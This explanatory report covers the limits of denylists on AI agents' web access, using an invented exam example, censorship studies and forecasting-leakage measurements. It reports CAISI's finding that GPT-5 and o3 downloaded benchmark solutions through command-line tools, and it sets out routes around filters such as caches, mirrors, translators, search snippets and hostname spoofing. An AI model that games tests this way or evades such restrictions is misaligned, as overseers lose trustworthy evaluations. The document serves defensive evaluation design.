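# Why denylists struggle to control what information an AI agent can reach

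## What is a denylist, and what is it supposed to keep from an agent?

A denylist is a list of destinations that a computer program may not contact, leaving all others open. An allowlist instead names the only destinations a program may contact. A destination is the address a request goes to, such as an IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), a domain like example.com, or a full URL, which adds the path to a particular page. Governments, employers and schools have long used such lists to control what people can reach online. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall et al., 2023) gives keywords, domain names, protocols and IP addresses as the usual entries.

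AI developers now apply denylists to agents as well. An agent is a language model that can use tools to search the web, fetch a page or run commands, then read the result and choose its next step. Developers usually want the denylist to stop an agent from finding the answers to a test it is taking, or from reading news from after the date when its knowledge is supposed to end. But the list contains only addresses, and it is far from clear that blocking them can control what an agent learns.

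### From the agent to the page

In an invented example, a history exam for AI systems includes a question about the year the observatory at Varnholt first recorded a comet. The answer is 1887. Somebody has posted the whole exam, with answers, on exam-answers.example, where this question is at the path /history/q41. The examiners want the agent to have web access because most of the exam requires research, but they put exam-answers.example on a denylist.

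The agent might find the page through a search service, which looks up the agent's query in an index and returns results. According to *Web search tool*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, each result includes a URL, a title, the page's age and content from the page. The agent's own machine never connects to exam-answers.example, so a filter on that machine's network has nothing to block, even though the search results can contain the year.

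If the agent already has the URL, it can ask a fetching tool to download the page. OpenAI's search tool can both search and fetch, and its records distinguish between running a search, opening a page and looking for something within a page. An agent with a command line can download a page without either tool by running a standard program such as curl. The program's connection starts inside the sandbox, the environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can use.

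Any machine that downloads a page goes through much the same steps, and a filter can be placed at each one. Educated Guesswork's *Network-based Web blocking techniques (and evading them)*, a blog post on web filtering, describes the options. The machine first asks a DNS server, the internet's directory, for the IP address of exam-answers.example. A filtering DNS server can return an error or a false address. It receives only the domain, so it cannot block one page on a site and allow another. The machine may also be able to use a different DNS server, and encrypted DNS prevents the local network from reading the query.

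Next the machine sends packets to the IP address. No client can hide this address, because the network needs it to deliver the packets. But many sites share an address, so a filter that blocks one site by its address also blocks every other site there. According to Educated Guesswork, every site on GitHub Pages, a free hosting service, seems to have the same address.

The machine then opens an encrypted connection using TLS, the protocol behind the "s" in https. Its first message normally includes the server's name in readable form, in a field called the Server Name Indication, because one IP address may serve many domains. A filter can use this field to block bad.foo.example while allowing good.foo.example, an example from Hall and colleagues. The machine sends the path to the page later, encrypted. Over unencrypted http, a network filter could read the path /history/q41 as well as the domain,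 but over https it can read only the domain, exam-answers.example.

Even the domain is becoming harder to read. A March 2026 standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), encrypts the server name too. An observer still learns which provider hosts the site, and Rescorla and colleagues note that ordinary DNS queries or the IP address may reveal the domain. Agent operators are better placed to see the domain than a national censor, because they usually control the machine the agent runs on and can turn these privacy features off.

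The same control lets them install a decrypting proxy, a server that sits between the agent's machine and the website and poses as each to the other. It can read the full URL and the page itself, but it works only if the machine trusts certificates that the proxy issues, so it suits companies and not internet providers. The built-in proxy for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, filters by the hostname that the client requests and doesn't decrypt traffic. Anthropic warns in its documentation that code in the sandbox could exploit this by presenting a permitted hostname while reaching another host, and it advises operators who need more protection to supply a proxy that decrypts.

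A filter can also sit inside the search or fetch tool, where encryption doesn't hinder it because the tool handles the URL before encryption and the page after decryption. The filtering rules can differ between search and fetch. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Server tools*, an operator may supply a list of allowed domains or a list of blocked ones, but not both in one request, and an entry for a domain covers its subdomains. For search, an entry may include a path. Fetch compares only domains, so an entry with a path never matches. If an examiner blocked exam-answers.example/history in both tools, those pages would be removed from the search results, but the agent could still fetch them.

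| Where the filter sits | What it can read | Smallest thing it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| DNS server | The domain, when the query comes to that server | exam-answers.example |
| IP filter | The numerical address | Every site at that address |
| Server-name filter | The domain, unless the client encrypts it | exam-answers.example |
| Decrypting proxy | The full URL and the text of the page | The single page at /history/q41 |
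| Search or fetch tool | The full URL and the text it returns | The single page, if the tool's rules accept paths |

Tool filters have other limits. OpenAI accepts at most 100 blocked domains, and filters may fail to block some of the domains listed. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a developer reported that blocked domains still appeared among the sources in 13 of 213 test cases. This was one person's test of one model, and the cause may be a bug that OpenAI can fix, but a denylist works only if the software enforces it correctly.

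A more lasting difficulty is that each of an agent's tools may pass through a different filter. In Claude Code, the sandbox's network rules cover shell commands, while the fetch tool follows separate rules. Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* describes another product, in which the model provider runs the search and the sandbox's allowlist governs the fetch. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* documents a third arrangement, for agents that run on the company's servers, in which a single allowlist governs the sandbox, the search tool and the fetch tool. An operator who chooses open access instead gets only a "general safety blocklist" on the sandbox, and must restrict the two web tools separately. Examiners who add exam-answers.example to one list may therefore leave other routes to the site open.

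### Why people restrict what agents can reach

Developers often use denylists to protect benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Many benchmarks are public, including their answers. When an agent's search returns material derived from the test, researchers call this search-time contamination, a term from *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes an appendix on the denylist Anthropic used for one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam. An earlier denylist for the same exam searched URLs for forbidden strings, according to *Section 8*, from a set of outside notes on a previous Anthropic system card.

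There is some evidence for this concern. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own agent tests for cheating. One test was Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions, each solved by finding a secret string. Reviewers confirmed three instances in which OpenAI's GPT-5 took the solution from write-ups on the web, and one in which the older o3 did. The numbers are small, newer models have since overtaken these two, and CAISI warned that its search might have missed cases. The agents used their command-line and Python tools to cheat. In one transcript, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs with curl and scanned them for the letters "HTB", part of the format of the secret string. A denylist inside a search tool would not have blocked that request, because curl does not go through the search tool.

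Forecasting tests ask an agent to predict a past event, such as an election, using only what was public before a cutoff date. A denylist of addresses enforces that cutoff poorly, because one newspaper's domain holds articles from before and after the date, and a single page can be edited after it. OpenAI's search tool has a mode that uses only cached or indexed pages, which stops live fetching but does not by itself impose a cutoff date. Software tests have a similar problem. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to fix real bugs from the past, and later versions of the same software contain the fixes. CAISI found that o3 had looked up the later code in 2 of 498 tasks.

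Some operators want to withhold hazardous material, such as help with biological weapons. For this purpose, developers also restrict the model itself. According to the Anthropic system card, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable has additional safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them for vetted users. Those safeguards apply to what people ask the model to do, regardless of which sites it can contact. A denylist would add to them, and it would need to meet a stricter standard than a list that protects a benchmark, because a single page of dangerous instructions might be all somebody needs, while a leaked benchmark answer affects the score on only one question.

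The remaining purpose is to keep agents away from malicious pages. A web page can contain text disguised as an instruction to the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives the example of a bug report containing a request for a coding agent to run a short script. The script sends the description of the latest code change to an attacker's server.

That example raises the outbound question of what an agent can send, change or damage outside the sandbox. The examiners face the inbound question of what the agent can learn. The two are easy to confuse because the same settings page often handles both, but a measure that helps with one may be useless for the other. OpenAI lets operators limit an agent to the request types meant for reading, chiefly GET, and refuse those meant for sending. This makes it harder for an agent to alter anything on an outside site,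 but it doesn't help the examiners, because an agent would use GET to read the answer page. It doesn't fully solve the outbound problem either. In *Claude API*, the programmer Simon Willison describes the common trick of telling a model to encode private data in a URL and fetch it, so that the read request itself carries the data out.

Whether a denylist can keep benchmark answers, later news or hazardous instructions from an agent is an inbound question throughout.

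### An address, a text and a fact

If the Varnholt examiners say they have "blocked the answer", they could mean that the agent cannot contact exam-answers.example. That claim is about an address, so a computer can enforce the block by comparing the destination of each request with a list of blocked addresses. The claim is true if the filter covers every tool and works as documented.

They could also mean that the agent cannot read the posted answer sheet, wherever it may be. Checking destinations can't ensure this, because the same text can be posted in many places. If a student uploads the sheet to GitHub, and GitHub is not on the denylist, the filter will follow its rule correctly and allow the download. Docker, whose software runs programs in isolated containers, cautions that its domain filter does not inspect the content of traffic, and that allowing github.com allows access to whatever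 its users have put there. To block the sheet itself, a filter has to read incoming content and recognise the text.

The examiners presumably want to keep the agent from learning the year except through the research the exam is meant to test. The year is the protected fact, which is the information the restriction exists to keep from the agent. A filter that recognised every copy of the answer sheet would not be enough to protect it, because the same fact can be worded differently or worked out from other facts. The observatory's own website might mention the comet of 1887 in a paragraph that shares no sentence with the answer sheet. A biography might say that the first comet came ten years after the observatory opened, and a tourist guide might date the opening to 1877. The model may even have learned the year in training, in which case it needs no network access.

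A denylist directly enforces only the rule about the address. It can still help with the other aims, and sometimes it will be enough. If exam-answers.example were the only place that gave the year, and the model had not already learned it, blocking the address would keep the fact from the agent too. But blocking the address does not show that these conditions hold, and the people who write the list neither control nor fully know what the rest of the web contains.

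In the SWE-bench case, CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the software packages their tasks required. o3 could see how somebody else had fixed a bug by querying GitHub for the latest code, or by having the package installer fetch the newest version and then reading the source on its own disk. A denylist that blocked GitHub would have closed the first route, but the second used a service that the agent needed to do the work.

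So it matters which of the three claims an operator checks. OpenAI's search tool can return the complete list of URLs that the model consulted, and the examiners could confirm that exam-answers.example is not on it. If the agent still answered 1887, they would know only that it did not read the year on that site.

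## What happens when blocked text is available through caches, mirrors or translators?

The Varnholt agent can read the answer sheet without contacting exam-answers.example if it finds a copy, meaning the same or nearly the same text at another address. People make some copies by reposting the text, but large services make many more by routinely copying web pages for their own purposes. Other services keep no copy but fetch a page for anyone who asks. A permitted service that fetches or rewrites a page on the requester's behalf is an intermediary.

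Since the early 2000s, researchers have measured how national censorship systems handle caches, mirrors and translators. Their measurements are relevant to AI agents because a national filter and an agent operator's denylist compare addresses in much the same way.

### How a permitted host delivers a blocked page

A search engine builds its index with a crawler, a program that downloads pages. For many years the large engines also kept the downloaded text in a cache and showed it to anyone who clicked a link beside the search result. If the crawler visited the answer sheet last week, the agent can request the stored copy from the search engine. The agent's machine then connects only to the search engine, which the denylist permits. Only the crawler contacted exam-answers.example, and it runs on a network that the examiners don't control.

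A web archive works the same way but also keeps old versions. The best known is the Wayback Machine, run since 1996 by the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library. If the owner of exam-answers.example deletes the answer sheet, a search engine's copy will probably disappear at the crawler's next visit or soon after, but an archived copy can stay up for decades.

A mirror is a host that republishes another site under its own address, often by copying it on a schedule. Site owners set up mirrors to spread a popular site's traffic across several hosts, but anyone can make one.

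A page translator does not need to store anything. The agent gives it an address and a language, and the translator downloads the page, translates it and sends back the result. The filter registers this as a connection to the translator. Web proxies, which people use to browse anonymously, do the same without changing the language. A language model can usually read several languages, so a French version of the answer sheet would serve an agent about as well as the English one, and the digits 1887 would be the same in both.

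When an agent gets a page through a cache, an archive or a translator, it usually puts the page's original address in the request. A filter could therefore search the whole URL for "exam-answers.example" and refuse any request that contains it. To read the whole URL over https, the filter needs to be in a decrypting proxy or inside the tool. This rule would still miss mirrors, whose addresses need not contain the original name.

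Caches, mirrors and translators all have practical limits. Dornseif (2003) described them in *Government mandated blocking of foreign Web content*, which assessed the Düsseldorf district government's orders for internet providers to block foreign websites. Mirrors suited older static sites, but copying a forum or a site that builds its pages from a database took great effort. Some translators failed on such pages or on pages behind a login, and translating each page took several extra steps. Google refreshed its cached copies only every few weeks. Dornseif disagreed with legal scholars who called circumvention easy, because most methods were complex or tedious, or needed a third party's help.

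Some of those limits burden a human reader with extra steps that may not hinder software. Others restrict an agent just as much. For example, if exam-answers.example showed its answers only after a login, no ordinary crawler or translator would have the text to pass on.

### Tests in China, Pakistan and Syria

In September 2002 China blocked Google. *Surfers Sneak Into Site Through the Back Door* (Katt, 2002) reported that users there reached the search engine during the ban through a mirror called elgooG. The government lifted the ban later that month, but a narrower control followed. The Berkman Center's *Replacement of Google with Alternative Search Systems in China* (2002) reported that in some parts of the country certain search terms now cut off a user's connection, and that "cache" seemed to be one of them.

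Two years later, the OpenNet Initiative's *Google Search & Cache Filtering Behind China's Great Firewall* (2004) showed how the control worked. The researchers connected to 37 Google servers, each with its own IP address, from 11 computers on four networks in China. All 37 answered ordinary requests, but the connection broke when the researchers requested a cached page. The filter was therefore matching a short piece of text that normally appeared in requests to Google's cache, rather than Google's addresses or domain. To confirm this, the researchers sent the same text to a server unrelated to Google, and the filter cut that connection too.

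Adding one character to the request got past the filter's rule for Google's cache. The request no longer matched the rule's pattern, but Google's servers ignored the extra character and returned the cached page. The filter had no rule for the caches of two other search engines, Yahoo and Gigablast.

Requests to Google's and Yahoo's caches contained the original page's address, so China's filter still caught any request where that address included a word on its general list of banned words. Requests to Gigablast's cache did not contain the original address, so the list didn't help there. The filter could read these addresses only because most web requests in 2004 were unencrypted.

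In Pakistan, blocked sites could still be reached in full. For *The Anatomy of Web Censorship in Pakistan*, Nabi (2013) started with a list of 597 sites that the telecommunications regulator had sent to internet providers for blocking. After removing duplicates, dead sites and entries for single YouTube videos, Nabi tested the remaining 307 from two universities, two homes and a mobile connection. The filters blocked 192 of them (62.5%) in the first round and 184 (59.9%) in a second round, after the country had begun moving to a centralised system.

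Nabi also requested all 307 sites through Google's cache and through CoralCDN, a peer-to-peer network that stored copies of websites to serve them faster. Every site was accessible by both routes. Bing and the Internet Archive gave similar results.

The score of 307 out of 307 slightly overstates the result, because about 120 of the sites were open anyway, but every site the filters did block was available from somewhere else. Another of Nabi's tests suggests why. Nabi attached each listed address to the end of a request to Google, and none of these requests triggered the filter. The system evidently didn't check for a blocked site's name inside a request to a permitted one.

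Both studies used test requests that researchers had made up, whereas the evidence from Syria records what ordinary users did. In October 2011 an activist group leaked logs from seven proxy servers that filtered the country's web traffic. *Censorship in the Wild* (Chaabane, De Cristofaro and colleagues, 2014) analysed the logs, which covered nine days and 751 million requests. Of these, 4,860 were for pages from Google's cache. The proxies let 99.7% of the cache requests through and refused 13. Twelve of the refused requests contained a banned word, and the other was for a cached Facebook page about the Syrian revolution.

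Chaabane and colleagues found that only a small number of the 4,847 cache requests were for pages that the proxies otherwise censored, including free-syria.com and a Facebook page about the revolution. Most people using the cache were presumably reading ordinary pages. The cache left a wide gap in the filter, but few people used it, and cache requests made up only about one in every 155,000 of all requests.

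Chaabane and colleagues also looked at web proxies and VPN services, which people use to get around filters. In a 4% sample of the logs, they found 821 such hosts. The Syrian system never filtered 92.7% of them, but these were mostly the less popular ones and received only a quarter of the requests. The system censored at least some requests to the other 60 or so, which included the busiest, apparently often because a URL contained a banned word such as "proxy".

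### How much of the web had a copy

An open cache is useful only if it holds the page. In *Characterization of Search Engine Caches* (2007), McCown and Nelson measured how often search engine caches did. In February 2006 they sent 5,200 one-word queries, drawn at random from an English dictionary, to each of four search engines and picked one of the first 100 results for each query. They tried to download each page from its own site and from the search engine's cache, then checked whether the Internet Archive had it.

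| Search engine | Results in its cache | Results in neither its cache nor the Internet Archive |
|---|---|---|
| MSN | 93% | 4% |
| Google | 80% | 5% |
| Yahoo | 80% | 11% |
| Ask | 9% | 55% |

The Internet Archive alone held 46% of the pages on average. About 4% of the results from Google, MSN and Yahoo no longer loaded from their original sites but were still in the cache.

McCown and Nelson warn that their method favoured long, popular pages in English. An answer sheet on a little-known site might well have been less likely to be copied elsewhere. But agents also find many of their pages through search, so the sample is biased towards pages an agent is likely to come across.

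McCown and Nelson could compare dates for about a third of the pages, and 84% of the cached copies of those pages were up to date. When a copy was out of date, the typical lag ranged from 5 days at MSN to 17 at Yahoo. A lag like that would hardly matter for the comet of 1887, since answer sheets rarely change. It could matter a great deal in a forecasting test, because a copy from last week may not contain this week's news.

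Only 19% of the copies were identical to the live page, although on average a copy and its original shared 72% of their ten-word sequences. If the examiners stopped blocking addresses and instead searched incoming pages for an exact duplicate of the answer sheet, they would miss most copies of this kind, and searching for shared phrases would work better.

### How censors replied

One response is to put the intermediaries on the denylist too, as Saudi Arabia had done by 2002. For *Documentation of Internet Filtering in Saudi Arabia*, Zittrain and Edelman spent two weeks that May sending requests through the national filter's proxy servers, with permission from the agency that ran them. Of the 64,557 pages they tried, 2,038 were blocked. The filter blocked many well-known proxy services, and further tests showed that it also blocked privacy services and page translators. These sites were a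 problem for the censor because they could fetch blocked pages, whatever their own content. Zittrain and Edelman thought the filtering would remain effective for most users, partly because they expected Saudi staff to keep closing such loopholes as the staff learned of them.

Companies that sold filtering software reached the same conclusion. The programmer Seth Finkelstein, who campaigned against such software, decrypted the blocklist of N2H2's product BESS and found an undocumented category named LOOPHOLE. His *Plea For A DMCA Exemption* reports that the category covered sites offering anonymity, privacy or translation, and even some that rewrote pages as a joke. Customers could not switch it off. His report *BESS vs The Google Search Engine (Cache, Groups, Images)* found that BESS banned Google's cached pages everywhere.

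Finkelstein opposed the product, but the reasoning behind the category is hard to dispute. A cache holds pages from millions of sites under one address, so a filter that judges only by that address has to allow all of them or none. A US federal court made the same observation in 2002, in a passage that Finkelstein quotes, and added that most cached pages would not match any category the filter was meant to block. A reader on the blog Freedom to Tinker argued that since Google offered a copy of any page, an effective filter would have to block Google.

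A government can also make translation services do the censoring. After Google discontinued its translation service in China, five services from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Youdao and Microsoft remained available there, and Ruo, Knockel and Reichert tested them in *Lost in Translation* (2024). They entered Chinese names and phrases that earlier research had found on other blocklists, looked for gaps in the translations and identified the words that caused each one. They found 11,634 separate censorship rules, mostly targeting political and religious content.

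Only Alibaba's service displayed an error when a rule applied. The other four left text out without saying so. Baidu and Youdao dropped the offending line or sentence. Tencent usually did the same, but 15 of its rules, all ways of writing Xi Jinping's name or title, removed the whole translation. Microsoft's Bing returned nothing. Silent omission may be harder to get around than an outright refusal, because a reader who sees no sign that text is missing has no reason to look elsewhere.

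Alibaba's and Bing's translators checked only the input, not the translation. Since most of the rules were in Chinese, a user could enter an English sentence and receive Chinese text that the service would have refused as input. Similarly, a filter for English phrases from the Varnholt answer sheet would miss them if the agent read the sheet in French.

Like the Chinese state, the examiners can add archives and translators to their denylist and inspect text that passes through their own tools. But they can't fine a translation company or revoke its licence, as Chinese law lets the state do, so they have no way to make an outside translator leave out the year of a comet.

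### Copies since the end of Google's cache

Google's public cache, which appears in all of these cache measurements, no longer exists. Search Engine Land's *Google Search completely kills the cache feature* reports that Google removed the cache links from its results in January 2024 and that the search command for cached pages stopped working that September. Google said the feature dated from a time when pages often failed to load. About two weeks before the command stopped working, Google began linking to the Wayback Machine instead. A Google spokesman told Search Engine Roundtable that many people, including researchers, valued seeing earlier versions of a page. A denylist can close this new route by blocking the Wayback Machine's domain, whereas closing the old one by domain meant blocking Google.

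Agents still use search caches when their search tools return stored text. An operator can control these caches more easily than Google's former public cache, because the search tool can check each result's original URL against the denylist.

The Wayback Machine is now probably the most important public store of old pages, but publishers are restricting what it can save. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that The New York Times told the journalism site Nieman Lab it was "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers. *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (Lozo, 2026) adds USA Today. By April 2026, 23 major news sites were blocking one of the Archive's common crawlers, according to an analysis cited in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). The Guardian still allows the crawler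 but keeps its articles out of the Wayback Machine's public interface. A later count in heise online's *Fighting AI training* found more than 340 local news sites limiting the Archive's access.

The publishers have much the same worry as the Varnholt examiners. They have tried to keep AI companies off their own sites, and they fear that the companies will collect the same articles from the Archive. So far their concern is mostly precautionary. In an FAQ, the Internet Archive quotes one of the Nieman Lab reporters as saying that none of the publishers could name an AI company that had done this. The Archive also says it limits how fast anyone can request pages and watches for automated scraping.

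These restrictions help a little in forecasting tests, since news articles are the pages most likely to give away later events. They do much less to protect a benchmark whose answers are on a personal site or in a code repository. The Archive's coverage is also incomplete. A Pew Research Center study cited by the Archive found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone a decade later, as were about a quarter of the pages across the whole ten-year sample. An analyst at the Archive found that the Wayback Machine had kept roughly 15% of the vanished pages, which suggests that many deleted pages have no copy there. That figure can't be compared directly with the 46% from 2006, which described popular search results and not pages that had disappeared.

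Machine translation can also leave permanent copies. If a site publishes automatic translations of other people's pages, the Varnholt sheet might turn up in Spanish at an unrelated address. Neither a rule blocking exam-answers.example nor a search for the English wording would catch it. Translation can garble names and technical terms, so the copy may be less useful for a question that depends on exact wording, but dates and numbers are more likely to survive.

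### The chance that one of twenty copies stays open

A denylist may block most copies of a text and still fail, because the agent needs only one. Suppose there are 20 copies of the answer sheet, and the denylist blocks each with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it blocks all 20 is *p*²⁰, so the chance that at least one stays open is 1 − *p*²⁰. This is 64% if *p* is 0.95 and 18% if *p* is 0.99. To get that chance below 5%, the examiners would have to block each copy with a probability of about 99.75%.

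| Number of copies | At least one open, if each is blocked with probability 0.95 | At least one open, if each is blocked with probability 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 5 | 23% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

These probabilities are invented, and they wrongly assume that each copy is blocked independently. Copies often share a host, and one rule can block the whole host, so the number of separate hosts matters more than the number of copies. In 2006 Pakistan wanted to block a single blog on Blogspot. According to Nabi, it had no means of doing that, so it blocked all of Blogspot for two months. If all 20 copies of the answer sheet are on one archive, and the examiners have a 95% chance of remembering to block it, the chance of an open copy is only 5%. If the copies are spread over four hosts, each blocked with the same probability, the chance is 19%.

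One rule can also block copies on several hosts. China's filter for banned words stopped some requests to Google's and Yahoo's caches because those requests contained the original address. Dornseif describes a neo-Nazi site that could be reached under 17 additional domain names. A domain filter would have needed an entry for each name, but one rule against the site's IP address would have blocked them all because they led to the same machine.

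When a rule that covers many copies fails, it also fails for all of them at once. China's filter cut off the cache on all 37 Google servers when the request took its usual form, but adding one character to the request opened the same cache. The filters in Pakistan and Syria had no general rule against Google's cache, and nearly everything in it was available. All these filters blocked or missed whole groups of copies, depending on whether a rule covered them and worked, rather than blocking 95% of copies at random.

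The chance of being blocked also varies from host to host. Anyone writing a denylist will think of the Wayback Machine, but perhaps not of a student's mirror on a small hosting service. Suppose the examiners are certain to block 19 of the 20 copies but have only a 20% chance of blocking the last, because it is on a site they have never heard of. On average they block 96% of the copies. If every copy had a 96% chance of being blocked, the formula would give a 56% risk of an open copy. The actual risk is 80%, the chance that they miss the last copy.

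The agent still has to find that site. Dornseif pointed out that people have to learn a mirror's address before they can use it, and doubted that they would share new addresses if they could share the content instead. An agent can find the address itself if a permitted search engine has indexed the mirror.

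## How much can an agent learn from search results and permitted pages?

An agent may be able to learn the year of the Varnholt comet without opening any page, original or copy. Suppose a search engine has indexed exam-answers.example, and the examiners have blocked the site in the fetch tool but not in the search tool. The agent searches for the comet, and one result shows the title "Varnholt Observatory: first comet, 1887" above a snippet, a short extract from the page. If the agent then tries to open the page, the fetch tool blocks the request, but the agent has already read the year in the title.

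### What a search result contains

Sometimes an agent can learn what it needs from a page's address alone, because many sites build the address from the headline, as in /history/varnholt-comet-1887. Website owners can ask crawlers to stay away from a page by listing it in a file called robots.txt. However, Google's *Robots.txt Introduction and Guide* warns that Google may still show the page's address if other sites link to it, along with the link text from those sites. Owners can also add a "nosnippet" tag, which removes the extract but leaves the address in the results, according to Google's *No page information in search results*.

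Search tools for agents often return more than a line or two. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a test of research agents on a fixed collection of documents, used a tool that returned the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each of five documents. For 86.5% of the questions, at least one of the documents known to be relevant had the answer within its first 512 tokens. The search still had to find that document, but an agent that found it might not need the rest.

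Much shorter extracts are useful too. *Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) removed a 25-token snippet from each search result and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by 2.9 to 6.8 percentage points across three collections, and the agent didn't make up the loss by searching more. The snippets mainly helped it choose what to fetch, so the experiment doesn't show how often 25 tokens contain an answer. But designers are getting better at selecting the most relevant text. The search system in *CORE* (2026) returns only the part of each passage that best matches the query, and agents using it answered more accurately than agents using two rival systems. If the query is an exam question and the passage comes from a blocked answer sheet, the returned part is probably the answer.

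*Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of search results revealing answers, taken from the logs of agents attempting BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions. One agent guessed that its question came from a benchmark and searched for the exact wording. A search result displayed part of a dataset record, including the answer, "1988-96", the years an author had worked as a probation officer. The agent gave those years, but it had already found them in independent sources, so the leak may not have changed its answer. In another case, a result displayed "Ground Truth Answer" and the name of a food shop. The agent then opened the research paper behind that result and asked for the answer again. A fetch filter could have blocked the paper, but only after the agent had seen the name.

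Many search engines choose snippets to match the query, so an agent can also read different parts of a blocked page by rewording its search. If the first snippet stops just before the year, a search for "Varnholt comet year" may return the next sentence.

Some tools return a summary instead of extracts. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a forecasting agent that receives snippets directly and can then have a cheaper model summarise the saved pages. If a blocked page reaches a summariser like this, the summary could include the year 1887 without the page's address, so a filter that looks for blocked addresses has to remove the page before the model summarises it.

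### How few bits an answer needs

Information theory measures in bits how much an agent must learn. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely answers, and choosing among *N* equally likely answers takes log₂ *N* bits. A multiple-choice question with four equally likely options therefore needs two bits. A key to 2,500 such questions needs 5,000 bits, or 625 bytes, which is about the space taken by 100 words of plain English. Without compression, the key is 2,500 letters long and fits on about one page.

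Dating the comet takes a little more information. If the agent knows only that the observatory recorded it in the nineteenth century, there are 100 possible years, and picking one takes about 6.6 bits. A permitted page that places the comet in the 1880s supplies half of that without giving the year.

An agent that already has a good guess needs even less information from search. Pang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions with no search at all. They warn that a strong model may guess candidates and use search only to check them. For example, an agent that suspects the answer is 1887 needs only a search result title that confirms the year.

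Even the number of search results can help. The system in *1 Billion Pages = 1 Million Dollars?* (2012) answered four-option questions from the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire*. Counting the results for each option worked surprisingly well. With refinements, such as measuring how close the question's words were to the answer's, the system reached about 75% accuracy, against 25% for random guessing. If its errors were spread evenly over the wrong options, that accuracy corresponds to about 0.8 of the two bits needed to identify the right option.

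These figures are minimums. They show that limiting how much text a tool returns is a weak defence, because a 25-token snippet can easily hold a year or a name. They don't show that anyone has published the key where a search engine can find it.

### How later news got past date filters

The best measurements of leakage through search come from forecasting tests, which often rely on a search engine's date filter to return only pages from before a cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked how well these filters work, using 393 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each cutoff was the day the question opened.

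A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question. The researchers ran them on Google with the "before:" filter and on DuckDuckGo with the date-range filter, aiming for about 100 pages per question. They collected 38,879 pages from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, compared each page with the question, its cutoff and its known answer, and scored the page's post-cutoff information from 0 (none, or irrelevant) to 4 (the answer itself).

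| Most serious leak on any page retrieved for a question | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| At least something on the topic | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| At least a weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| At least a major leak | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all the pages contained information from after the cutoff. The share was 46% to 48% for questions that opened in 2021 or 2022 and 27% to 28% for those from 2025. El Lahib and colleagues think this is because older pages have had longer to pick up new material.

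They also tested whether the leaks affected forecasts, using 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025, after gpt-oss-120b's knowledge cutoff. For each question, Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model read different groups of pages and gave a probability for each event. The researchers graded it with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

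| Pages the model received | Average number of pages | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| Only pages with no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Weak hints, major leaks and answers | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Major leaks and answers | 4.8 | 0.108 |
| Answers only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

The clean pages barely helped, while a few leaky ones more than halved the score. The model did slightly worse when it had only the pages that gave the answer, perhaps because it had less material to check what it read against.

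The test probably overstates what an ordinary agent would gain. The researchers chose questions with a known leak and gave the model only the leaky pages, whereas an agent has to find them among other pages. If 2 or 3 pages out of 100 gave the answer, an agent that opened 10 at random would have roughly a one-in-four chance of opening at least one of them. The real chance is probably higher, because agents don't choose at random and a page that answers the question is likely to look relevant.

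El Lahib and colleagues also point out that the same model, gpt-oss-120b, judged the pages and made the forecasts. If it misread a page in a way that happened to match the true outcome, it could score the page as a leak and later forecast correctly from the same misreading. Another model might have gained less from those pages.

Human checks give some support to the judge model's scores. Two people scored 134 pages, and the judge matched them exactly on 76.1% when the two lowest scores were counted as one. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores. But the researchers also consulted these pages while refining the judge's instructions, so it could agree with people less often on new pages.

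### Which of these leaks apply to a denylist

A date filter excludes pages by the date a search engine gives them, whereas a denylist excludes them by address, so the 71% and 81% are not estimates of how often a denylist would fail. El Lahib and colleagues found four ways that later information got past the date filters, and three of them could also defeat a denylist.

Related-article boxes are the clearest case. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filter returned a 2016 article that was harmless in itself, but a box on the page included a snippet about a launch in December 2023. Similarly, a permitted page can display the headline and first line of a blocked one, so the agent receives text from the blocked page while contacting only the permitted address.

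Pages also change. For the same question, the filter returned a database of missile tests that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. A denylist has this problem too, because a page that was harmless when the examiners checked it may contain the answer a month later.

An agent can also learn from what a page leaves out. One question asked whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, and the filtered search returned a CNN timeline of their conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline listed no war, so a reader could infer that there hadn't been one. El Lahib and colleagues never gave this kind of evidence the top score, because a source may have left out something that happened.

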